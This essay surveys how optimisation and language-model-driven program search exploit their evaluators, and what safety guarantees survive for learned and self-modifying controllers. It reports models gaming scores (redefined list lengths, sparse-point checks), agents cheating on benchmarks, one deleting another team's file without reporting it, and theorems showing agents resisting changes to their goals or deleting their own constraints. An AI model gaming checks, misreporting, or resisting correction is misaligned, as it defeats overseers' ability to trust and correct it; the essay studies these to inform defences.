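Evolutionary searches exploited errors in their scoring long before language models took part. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases reported by researchers. In one, an algorithm for repairing software scored candidate programs by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and others then received perfect scores. In another, a researcher tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so they passed the test and kept copying faster outside it.

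A language model can write far more elaborate exploits than random mutation can. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that exploits were a frequent failure. One user reported that a program had defined its own list type and redefined its length. An evaluator that reads the length of such a list gets whatever number the program supplies. The evaluator could avoid this by accepting only plain numbers and counting them itself.

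Georgiev and colleagues also saw programs exploit gaps in the evaluator. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator can check it at only finitely many points. For example, 0.05 − sin²(10πx) equals 0.05 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so it passes a check there, but it falls to −0.95 halfway between them. This breaks the measurement condition, and a search that rewards large violations between the points will tend to find them.

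The AlphaEvolve team put common exploits it had recorded into the instructions for a second AI agent, which criticises an evaluator before the search starts. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, this agent was effective at identifying common loopholes, but exploits still often emerged during the search.

Other developers inspect the programs after scoring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system in which coding agents edit and test programs over many steps. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.634. Without a check for exploits, Vesper recorded scores above 10¹⁰ when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex.

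A score gained through an exploit does more harm in an evolutionary search than in a single test. Vesper usually picks parents from the best-scoring fifth of the population, so a program with a successful exploit can soon become a parent of many new programs. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore had a second agent read each program and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents. In the two settings with GPT-5.2-Codex, the agent flagged averages of 7.8% and 16.6% of programs. It flagged none from GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, a cheaper and less capable model.

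They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from two models, one task and two runs per setting. The reviewing agent also used the cheaper model, so it may have missed subtle exploits by the stronger one. The runs without a reviewer also support this conclusion, since the cheaper model's highest scores in them stayed plausible.

The benefit of the reviewer is less clear. After Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3, the best result from GPT-5.2-Codex was 2.63599 with or without a reviewer. With the cheaper model, the reviewer used part of the budget and the results were slightly worse. A simple calculation can replace some of the reviewer's work. The areas of the circles add up to at most 1, so the radii can add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must be wrong, although a false score of 2.7 would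 still pass.

### When an exact checker exists

Circle packing also allows a much stronger check. A short program can confirm that each of the 26 circles lies inside the square and that the centres of each of the 325 pairs are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. If the program reads only the final coordinates and runs where the candidate cannot alter it, any packing that passes is valid, apart from rounding errors in the check, even if the search was entirely heuristic. In Vesper, by contrast, each agent works on a copy of the repository that includes the evaluation code.

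*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, at a total cost of $28. The system is a single Python script that makes one language-model call per round. Its initial program used a penalty method to search for packings, and an independent verifier checked each result before it was accepted. Errors in the penalty could therefore waste search time but couldn't turn an overlapping arrangement into a record.

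*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the same approach to grids of zeros and ones. The aim is to include as many ones as possible without creating a forbidden pattern. A program can check exactly whether a finished grid is valid. A valid grid proves that at least as many ones as it contains are possible, but it doesn't prove that no better grid exists.

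Exact checking can also extend to general statements. AlphaEvolve found a new construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean accepted. AlphaProof could not do the same for a related construction in four dimensions, so the mathematicians checked that proof by hand.

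A controller rarely has such a checker, because its constraint applies to every situation the machine may encounter. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs that land a simulated spacecraft. The programs ran in a sandbox with restricted functions, and any that crashed or output an invalid action received the lowest possible score. The best program, 59 lines long, succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO after about as much simulated experience, but its average reward was 144, compared with 214 for PPO.

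Each program was scored on only ten episodes, so a difference of ten percentage points is weak evidence that the program lands more reliably. Its clearer advantage is that engineers can read its rules, such as firing the main engine when the craft descends too fast, and could try to verify them. The sandbox protects the computer, and the score for invalid actions keeps the program's output legal, but neither prevents a legal sequence of actions from crashing the spacecraft.

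Researchers have also begun to evolve the learning process. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to rewrite five components of a reinforcement learning algorithm, first separately and then together. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar search in which an agent changes its own code.

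## Why guarantees lapse for heuristic learners

Because controllers rarely have an exact checker, engineers often fall back on theorems about the method. A short argument tells against doing so when the controller is a heuristic learner:

1. Penalties, clipping and genetic search guarantee that a constraint holds only under the conditions of specification, measurement, solution and stationarity.
2. Nobody has shown that heuristic learners meet these conditions.
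3. Therefore the guarantees do not carry over to heuristic learners.

A controller may still be safe when its guarantee lapses, because only the proof is missing. For example, if a cart's learner has settled on x = 2.1, the cart stops 20 cm short of the wall whether or not anyone could have proved that it would.

The first premise is also too broad, because some guarantees need fewer conditions than others:

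| Guarantee | Specification | Measurement | Solution | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller trained with a penalty meets its constraint | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Genetic search ends at the best feasible candidate | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| A barrier filter keeps the cart off the wall | needed | needed | not needed | needed |
| A clipped command stays in its range | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

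The last guarantee covers only the command, so the cart can still hit the wall. The argument therefore applies mainly to the first two rows and to filters that rely on a learned model.

### The best remaining route

Suppose the search returns x = 1, and the cart hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The engineers add a heavy penalty for any x between 0.9 and 1.1 and search again. Every x from 0 to 1 gives the same time to the mark, 1.73 seconds, because the cart is still accelerating when it passes the mark. The second search may well return x = 0.8, which scores as well as x = 1 did before the penalty but sends the cart into the wall faster, at 3.1 m/s.

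Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI system with the goal of making people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. As the system becomes more capable, it plans to use cocaine, then a new drug the penalties don't cover, then to pay people to administer heroin, then to advertise it. Each penalty seems to work until the system can find further options.

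Yudkowsky expects this only under certain conditions. The system must search for whatever serves its goal, so that options similar to the blocked one also score well. There must be too many relevant options for anyone to describe them all, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square works almost like it. The cart is nearly as simple, and its engineers could have banned every x below 2 at once. By contrast, the word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules whose boundary is very complicated.

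Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises an explicit goal with a few bad solutions ruled out, because such a design looks hopeless for many reasons. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He expects they will, including the designs Christiano favours. Even if Christiano is right about advanced AI, his objection is weaker for controllers, since engineers routinely train them on an explicit reward with penalties added.

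A better objection is that blocking one route can still help a great deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 AI models not to cheat on a benchmark. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although some of the remaining cheating moved to other routes. The comparison is loose because an instruction is not a penalty in the objective.

Cheating rates also vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted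 a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

No theorem guarantees that GPT-6.2 Astra won't cheat, yet it cheated in fewer than one run in 100. A system can therefore behave fairly well without a guarantee, but the observed rate would still give a 55% chance of at least one cheat over 100 independent tasks.

### Errors that a search finds

Engineers often cannot calculate whether a controller meets its constraint, so they train a second network to estimate whether it does. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, a search that relies on them can choose a controller that violates the constraint.

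Suppose a search compares candidates that would all run 0.2 m too far. An estimator predicts each overrun with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 m. A candidate passes if its predicted overrun is zero or less, which takes a favourable error of two standard deviations. Only 2.3% of these bad candidates pass, but a search can try many of them:

| Bad candidates tried | Chance that at least one passes |
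|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

If the bad candidates are also faster than the good ones, a search that keeps the fastest passing candidate will return a bad one whenever any bad one passes. Halving the estimator's standard deviation delays the problem. The chance that at least one of 1,000 bad candidates passes is then only 3%, but with a million bad candidates, at least one would almost certainly pass.

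Real errors are rarely independent, and they tend to be largest where the estimator has no data. Suppose a cart brakes at 1 m/s², and a program learns its stopping distance from runs at 0.5 and 1 m/s, in which the cart stopped in 0.125 and 0.5 m. A straight line through those two points is wrong by at most about 3 cm between them. At 3 m/s, the line predicts 2 m, but the true distance is 4.5 m.

A learner rewarded for speed will move towards high speeds, where this estimate is far too optimistic. If the estimate had been too pessimistic there, the learner would have stayed away and the error would have done little harm. Optimisation therefore tends to select candidates whose estimates are too optimistic.

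The same thing happens when the estimate is a reward, so developers who train models by reinforcement learning have to design the tasks carefully, as NIST, the US standards agency, points out.

### What training reaches and where it leads

There is no general proof that training a neural network will find the best controller. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that we cannot in general expect a reinforcement learning controller to reach even a near-optimal policy. They add that once learning has stopped, it may be difficult or impossible to tell whether the learned behaviour is safe in every situation. Proofs of global convergence exist for special cases, such as extremely wide networks fitted to a fixed set of examples, but a controller that learns by trial and error keeps changing the examples it learns from.

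A proof that training always reached the optimum would solve only part of the problem. A stronger search can find a region where the penalty no longer works, as with the cubic objective earlier, and can try more candidates against the same faulty estimator. So a more capable learner may come closer to meeting the solution condition while making mistakes in specification and measurement more dangerous.

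Assuming stationarity can cause trouble even if the world never changes, because a new controller may visit states the old one never reached. Suppose the last metre of the original cart's track before the wall is wet, which halves the braking force. The old controller, with x = 2.5, always stops on the mark, where the wet patch begins, so its records contain no sign of the patch. Based on those records, x = 2.1 should leave 20 cm to spare, but the cart would enter the wet patch at 1.8 m/s and hit the wall at 1.1 m/s.

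The second premise therefore holds for an ordinary network trained by trial and error, but engineers can sometimes build a guarantee around such a learner with fewer of the conditions.

### Restricting the choice of actions

Perkins and Barto let the learner choose only among controllers that are safe to use in any order. They design these controllers with a Lyapunov function, a number L that depends on the machine's state and falls as the machine approaches its goal. One example is the energy of a ball rolling to a halt.

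Their first theorem assumes that L is positive everywhere outside the goal region, and that every permitted action either takes the machine into that region or lowers L by at least Δ. The machine then reaches the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up, using the starting value of L. Otherwise L would fall to zero or below outside the region, contradicting the first assumption. If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, the machine needs at most 20 steps, even if the learner picks permitted actions at random.

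A second theorem covers machines with random disturbances. If L has an upper limit and each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it by Δ, the machine eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on how long this takes.

One test of the method used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so a controller had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. An upright, balanced pendulum had an energy of 2 in the units used, so L was set to 2 minus the current energy. In the most restricted version, the learner could only switch between two controllers that push in the direction of motion, which always adds energy. Once the energy reached 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted upright.

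| | Only energy-adding controllers | Constant pushes also permitted | No energy-based controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 tests that reached the goal | 100% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| Average time in those tests | 25.4 s | 70.7 s | 584 s |
| Average time in the last 1,000 tests | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Longest test | 35.2 s | timed out | timed out |

The restricted learner did much better at first, but after training it took about 12% longer than the least restricted one. The faster learners sometimes pushed against the motion to reverse the pendulum quickly. This briefly removes energy, so the restriction rules it out.

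The middle column shows that offering safe actions is not enough if the learner can ignore them. During learning, this agent picked one action in ten at random, so it was certain to add energy eventually, and it reached the goal every time. In tests it made no random choices and sometimes got stuck.

The trade-off was similar for a simulated robot arm. The restriction raised the average cost at the end of training from 284 to 320, but lowered the highest cost in any single test from 244,510 to 2,412.

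This approach removes the solution condition, since the theorem covers every learner. It also handles new states, because the proof covers every state the machine can reach. Arbital recommends this kind of restriction, which uses a list of permitted strategies instead of a growing list of forbidden ones.

The guarantee requires engineers to know how the machine behaves and to find a suitable Lyapunov function, which Perkins and Barto concede may not be easy. They also point out that when the dynamics are known, the learner could train in simulation anyway, where failures do no harm. The method mainly suits tasks such as stabilising a machine or bringing it to a target. Control barrier functions use related reasoning to keep a machine out of danger. The theorem also assumes separation, so it does not cover a learner that can add its own controllers to the list.

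### Exploring within a confidence bound

Without a good model of the machine, the learner has to experiment on the machine itself. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for such cases. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe, and tries a new setting only if its results so far imply that the new one is safe too.

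The cart gives a simple version without measurement noise. Suppose the engineers measure the gap between the stopped cart and the wall, and assume that it changes by at most L metres for each metre of change in x, where L is now a Lipschitz constant. The true rate of change is 2, and they set L to 2.5. At x = 3 the gap is 2 m, so under their assumption it cannot reach zero until x falls to 3 − 2/2.5 = 2.2, and the program may try 2.2. There it measures a gap of 0.4 m, so it may try 2.04 next, and so on.

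| Assumed L | Lowest x permitted after the first run | Result if the program always tries the lowest permitted x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | safe, and within 1 cm of x = 2 after 21 more runs |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | safe, and within 1 cm of x = 2 after 3 more runs |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | hits the wall at 1.6 m/s on the next run |

Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every setting. SafeOpt calculates a confidence interval from these and uses its lower end in place of the measured gap. From the settings it has certified as safe, it picks out those that might be the best or might extend the safe set, then tries the one with the widest interval.

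Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried in a run is safe. This bound covers the whole run, so the risk doesn't add up from one trial to the next.

The original SafeOpt defined safety as keeping performance above a threshold. But a robot can perform well on average and still be dangerous, for example if its controller follows a path closely but sometimes overshoots. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extended SafeOpt to handle several constraints separate from the objective, and used it to tune the controller of a real quadrotor drone.

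SafeOpt addresses the measurement condition because its confidence intervals are wide where it has little data, so an optimistic prediction there is not enough to make a setting permissible. Safety also doesn't depend on finding the best setting. But the function has to stay the same during the run, and the constraint still has to match what the engineers want.

SafeOpt may never reach the best controller, because it can't cross an unsafe region to get from one safe region to another. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, found such separate safe regions when tuning a robot arm. Their algorithm learns backup controllers while it explores the first region. It then tries controllers outside that region and switches to a backup before the arm becomes unsafe. This requires frequent measurements of the arm's state and a known limit on how far the arm can move between them.

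SafeOpt also suits small problems better than large ones. Most versions divide the settings into a grid. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 settings and ten parameters give 10 billion. For a neural controller with a quarter of a million weights, the grid would be far too large to use.

The most serious drawback is that the width of the confidence intervals depends on a constant engineers usually don't know. This constant, B, is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and roughly measures how irregular the function can be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot at present derive such a bound from the knowledge they typically have.

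The original formula is impractical even when B is known. For the tenth trial, with δ = 0.05 and the term for the function's complexity set to 1, the interval extends at least 211 standard deviations on each side of the prediction. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, all earlier implementations instead used a rule of thumb, usually 2 standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. They showed in simulations that these shortcuts can lead to violations. A newer formula gives much narrower intervals, but it also requires B.

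Guessing B does not solve the problem. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a value that is too low can easily lead to unsafe trials, and one that is too high can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee when users simply pick a value.

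Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, much as in the cart table. Engineers can sometimes get these from physics or a detailed simulator. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting exploration is safe with high probability. This is progress, but data from a few settings cannot limit a function's values at untested settings without a further assumption.

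### Testing the finished controller

A guarantee can also ignore how the learner found its controller and depend on a test of the result. Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, include such a test. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas and colleagues (2019) let users define undesirable behaviour through a function g that is positive when a solution behaves badly. The designer has to produce an algorithm whose solutions satisfy

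Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses δ. A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test does not show with enough confidence that g ≤ 0, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution.

An overview from the University of Massachusetts uses grade predictions for 43,303 students to illustrate the problem. It compares how much standard learning algorithms over-predict grades, on average, for men and for women. A user could define a large difference between the two averages as undesirable.

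For the cart, the simplest test is to count collisions. If the true collision rate is 1%, the chance of 299 runs without a collision is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 collision-free runs rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 collision-free runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million.

The engineers must not use the test runs for training, and they must account for every candidate they test. If they test 20 bad candidates that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This is the same effect that lets a search exploit an estimator. To keep the total risk at 5%, they can allow each candidate only a 0.25% chance of a false pass, which raises the number of clean runs each candidate needs from 299 to 597.

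Such a test removes the solution condition, since it doesn't matter how the search found the candidate. It also helps with measurement, because the engineers observe what the controller does instead of relying on an estimate that the search may have exploited. They also see which new states the controller visits. In the wet-floor example, the first test run at x = 2.1 would have ended in a collision.

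The drawback is that the test requires a collision, which may cause damage unless the engineers can use an accurate simulator or recorded data. The result also applies only to the version of the controller tested, under the conditions of the test, so the controller must be tested again after any further learning.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) reports that strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. "Quasi-Seldonian" algorithms rely on approximations and need less data, but they keep the probability of undesirable behaviour only approximately below δ.

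### Why no free lunch does not settle the matter

The no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, may seem to rule out all such guarantees. It shows that all methods that learn about a function only by trying points, including random guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible function on a finite set, provided they never repeat a point.

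Suppose a cart has ten possible braking points, each either safe or unsafe, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. After engineers test nine points and find them all safe, two patterns remain, one with a safe tenth point and one with an unsafe one. If all patterns were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so the engineers have learned nothing about the tenth point from the nine tests.

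A real cart that can stop when it brakes 2.2 m from the wall can also stop when it brakes earlier. Only 11 of the 1,024 patterns fit that rule, and one safe run at the shortest braking distance shows that all ten points are safe. The theorem's average includes many functions that no physical cart could produce, so it is a poor guide to how a method will do on real carts.

The theorem applies to every method that learns only by trying points, not just to heuristic learners. Averaged over all possible functions, genetic search does no better or worse than any other such method. The theorem doesn't apply to a classical solver because the solver starts with the machine's equations, which are an assumption about the world. Sui and colleagues call their own task hopeless without any assumptions about the function. They can prove their safety theorem because they assume a safe starting point and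 a limit on how irregular the function can be.

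## What can be proved about systems that rewrite themselves

Penalties, clipping and selection rules are implemented in code. If a system can edit that code, they constrain the system only as long as the code stays unchanged. The earlier guarantees therefore require the code to be kept separate from what the system can edit.

The simplest way to secure a rule is to keep its enforcement out of the system's reach. If a circuit in the cart's motor limits the force to 2 newtons, no change to the software can raise it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that a system without write access might still undermine a rule by influencing its operator, or by exploiting bugs and the physical limits of its hardware. The system also can't improve any part that engineers lock away.

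If the system can modify the rule, engineers can still try either to remove any incentive to do so or to check every change before it takes effect. Most of the theorems concern these two approaches.

### Constraints inside and outside the goal

Suppose a program tunes the cart's braking point x and can also edit its own source code. It makes any edit that it predicts will improve its score. The engineers have kept the cart off the wall either with a penalty of 0.2 seconds per metre of overrun, added to the cart's time, or with a clip that raises any x below 2 to 2. With the clip, the objective is the time alone. The table gives the scores in seconds, where lower is better:

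| Constraint | Keep it (x = 2) | Delete it (x = 1), by the present objective | Delete it (x = 1), by the objective after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside the objective | 1.83 | 2.13 | 1.73 |
| Clip outside the objective | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

A program that scores edits by its present objective keeps the penalty, because without it the cart would overrun by 2 m, which that objective penalizes by 0.4 seconds. It deletes the clip, because nothing in its objective penalizes hitting the wall. A penalty may therefore last longer than clipping in a learner that can rewrite itself, even though clipping gives an ordinary learner the stronger guarantee.

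A goal can outlast a constraint, even though both are lines of code, because the program uses its goal to evaluate edits, including edits to the goal. This protection disappears if the program scores edits by the objective it will have afterwards, as the last column shows. The protection also applies to badly chosen penalties. The program would keep a penalty of only 0.1 seconds per metre just as reliably, and the cart would still hit the wall at about 1 m/s.

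### The Gödel machine

The strictest way to evaluate an edit is to require a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms about its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards.

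The machine works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, each for a limited time.
2. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
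4. When it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite proved better than leaving the code unchanged is therefore also better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. The proof also accounts for later rewrites, because their effects are part of the utility being compared. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes, without requiring proofs, that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will not choose to modify that function.

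The requirement for proof is not permanent either. In some environments the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as it can, so it may delete its proof searcher to save time. If the axioms later turn out to misdescribe the environment, the machine may have no way to correct itself.

A Gödel machine uses proofs to secure separation, but it still depends on specification, measurement and stationarity, because its proofs are about its axioms. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two input bits are both 1. If the machine found an easy way to make its sensors send those bits, it could prove that doing so was an improvement.

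The design must also pass over any change it can't prove is an improvement. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic. Time is usually a tighter limit. At first, the searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. With ten instructions to choose from, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search takes roughly 3 trillion years. Simple tasks can have much shorter proofs. The machine can also speed up its searcher, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by testing its changes instead of proving that they help.

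### Agents that judge changes by their present goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* what an agent would do if it could make any change to itself at any time. Their model doesn't count ordinary learning as self-modification. A standard algorithm such as Q-learning behaves differently as its history grows, but the rule that turns that history into its next action stays fixed.

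They compare three ways for an agent to evaluate its future:

| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | the present one | replaces its goal with a trivial one |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will have then | makes only harmless changes |

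One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for making legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. The hedonistic agent types the command because every future then gets the top score. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it predicts that it will play on as before. The realistic agent does not type the command because it predicts that it would then stop trying to win, an outcome that scores lower under its current utility function.

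The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent acts optimally by its original utility function and could switch to a policy that would do worse, by that function, in some possible next situation. Keeping the old policy has a higher expected value, so the agent does not switch. Its next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the following step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as running the same policy with faster code, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification.

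This is a strong result, but an agent that keeps its goal can still cause problems. If the designers of the cart find that 0.1 seconds per metre is too small a penalty, a realistic agent will resist their attempt to raise it. An agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns what people want will prefer to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues list both problems and note that their theorem does not cover the agent's inputs, so the chess player might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

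### Small errors that grow

The theorem also requires an agent that always picks the best available action, and no heuristic learner is known to do that. Tětek and colleagues therefore studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. They found that self-modification can make such agents exponentially worse over time. At step t, the agent can have lost up to

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

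of its future value compared with an agent that did not modify itself, where γ is the discount factor. The second term is the most that any agent can obtain.

The cause is discounting, which makes distant losses look small. Suppose the agent can earn at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so a perfect future is worth 100. An edit that makes the agent useless from step 918 onwards loses all of that value when measured at step 918, but only 0.0099 when discounted back to the first step. If the agent's margin of error ε is 0.01, it may accept the edit.

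By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, or slightly wrong beliefs about the world, loses no more with self-modification than without it. Its losses don't grow from step to step, but they can still be large. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can cause a loss of up to 2 out of 100, and an error of 0.01 in the beliefs can cause a loss of up to 99.5.

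These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out people who notice the decline and intervene. Still, it shows that the proof for realistic agents fails as soon as optimisation is slightly imperfect. An engineer with a heuristic learner usually doesn't know ε, and so can't rely on the learner's goals to protect its constraints.

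### Why no gate can judge every program

Engineers can instead put a gate between the system and its code, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the present system as a program p and the proposed one as a program q. The gate must always give an answer. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

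Their first theorem shows that no gate is both sound and complete if p and q can be any programs. It uses a very simple score: a program gets 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it gets 0. The proof has four steps:

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Suppose somebody has built a gate that is both sound and complete.
2. Write a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p by q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
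3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Step 2 requires q to contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that such programs exist. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are classical and that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, which is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They also checked their main theorems in Lean.

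The theorem rules out a gate that combines safety with full progress. A gate can still be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. If a gate rejects q, it only misses an improvement. A different gate could correctly accept q, but it would fail on some other program. For engineers who mainly want to avoid harm, missing some improvements may matter little.

A Gödel machine changes itself only when it has a valid proof that the change is an improvement. This rule is sound as long as the proof system is, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

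Adding randomness does not avoid the theorem. If a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every proposal, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a system can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a fixed computer program, but this doesn't show that human oversight works.

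The impossibility depends on letting the system propose arbitrary programs, so restricting the edits helps more. If a program can change only the cart's braking point, x, a gate can calculate the stopping distance and time for any x and accept exactly those values that are at least 2 and give a shorter time than the current one.

### When the score rises and performance falls

A gate can also stop each test after T steps. Moser and colleagues prove that if the system makes a limited number of proposals, such a gate can find an improvement whenever the proposals include one, and accept only improvements. The troublesome program q no longer works, because the gate runs candidates for up to T steps and so takes longer than T steps itself. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

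But "improvement" now means a better score within the time limit. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks and can solve all of them, but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Each update speeds up one task and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
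| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every update because the measured score rises each time, but the agent loses half of its abilities. The measurement condition has failed because the test stops before the losses appear. Nobody has tampered with the gate, and no program in the chain refers to itself.

The cart can do the same. With x = 1 it passes its mark after 1.73 seconds and hits the wall after 2.05 seconds. A gate that stops each test at 1.9 seconds would accept x = 1 as faster than x = 2 and record no collision.

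Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow solutions that the updates had destroyed. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

### Keeping the system able to learn

Self-modification can also undermine learning, because a system that keeps extending its own model may make the model so flexible that it can no longer learn reliably from its data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this happens in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

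They measure flexibility by capacity. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. In one of their examples, a learner labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 points, even random ones, so a perfect score on 20 examples is no evidence that the learner will label the next point correctly. If every increase in the degree improves the fit, a learner that optimizes only fit will keep raising the degree.

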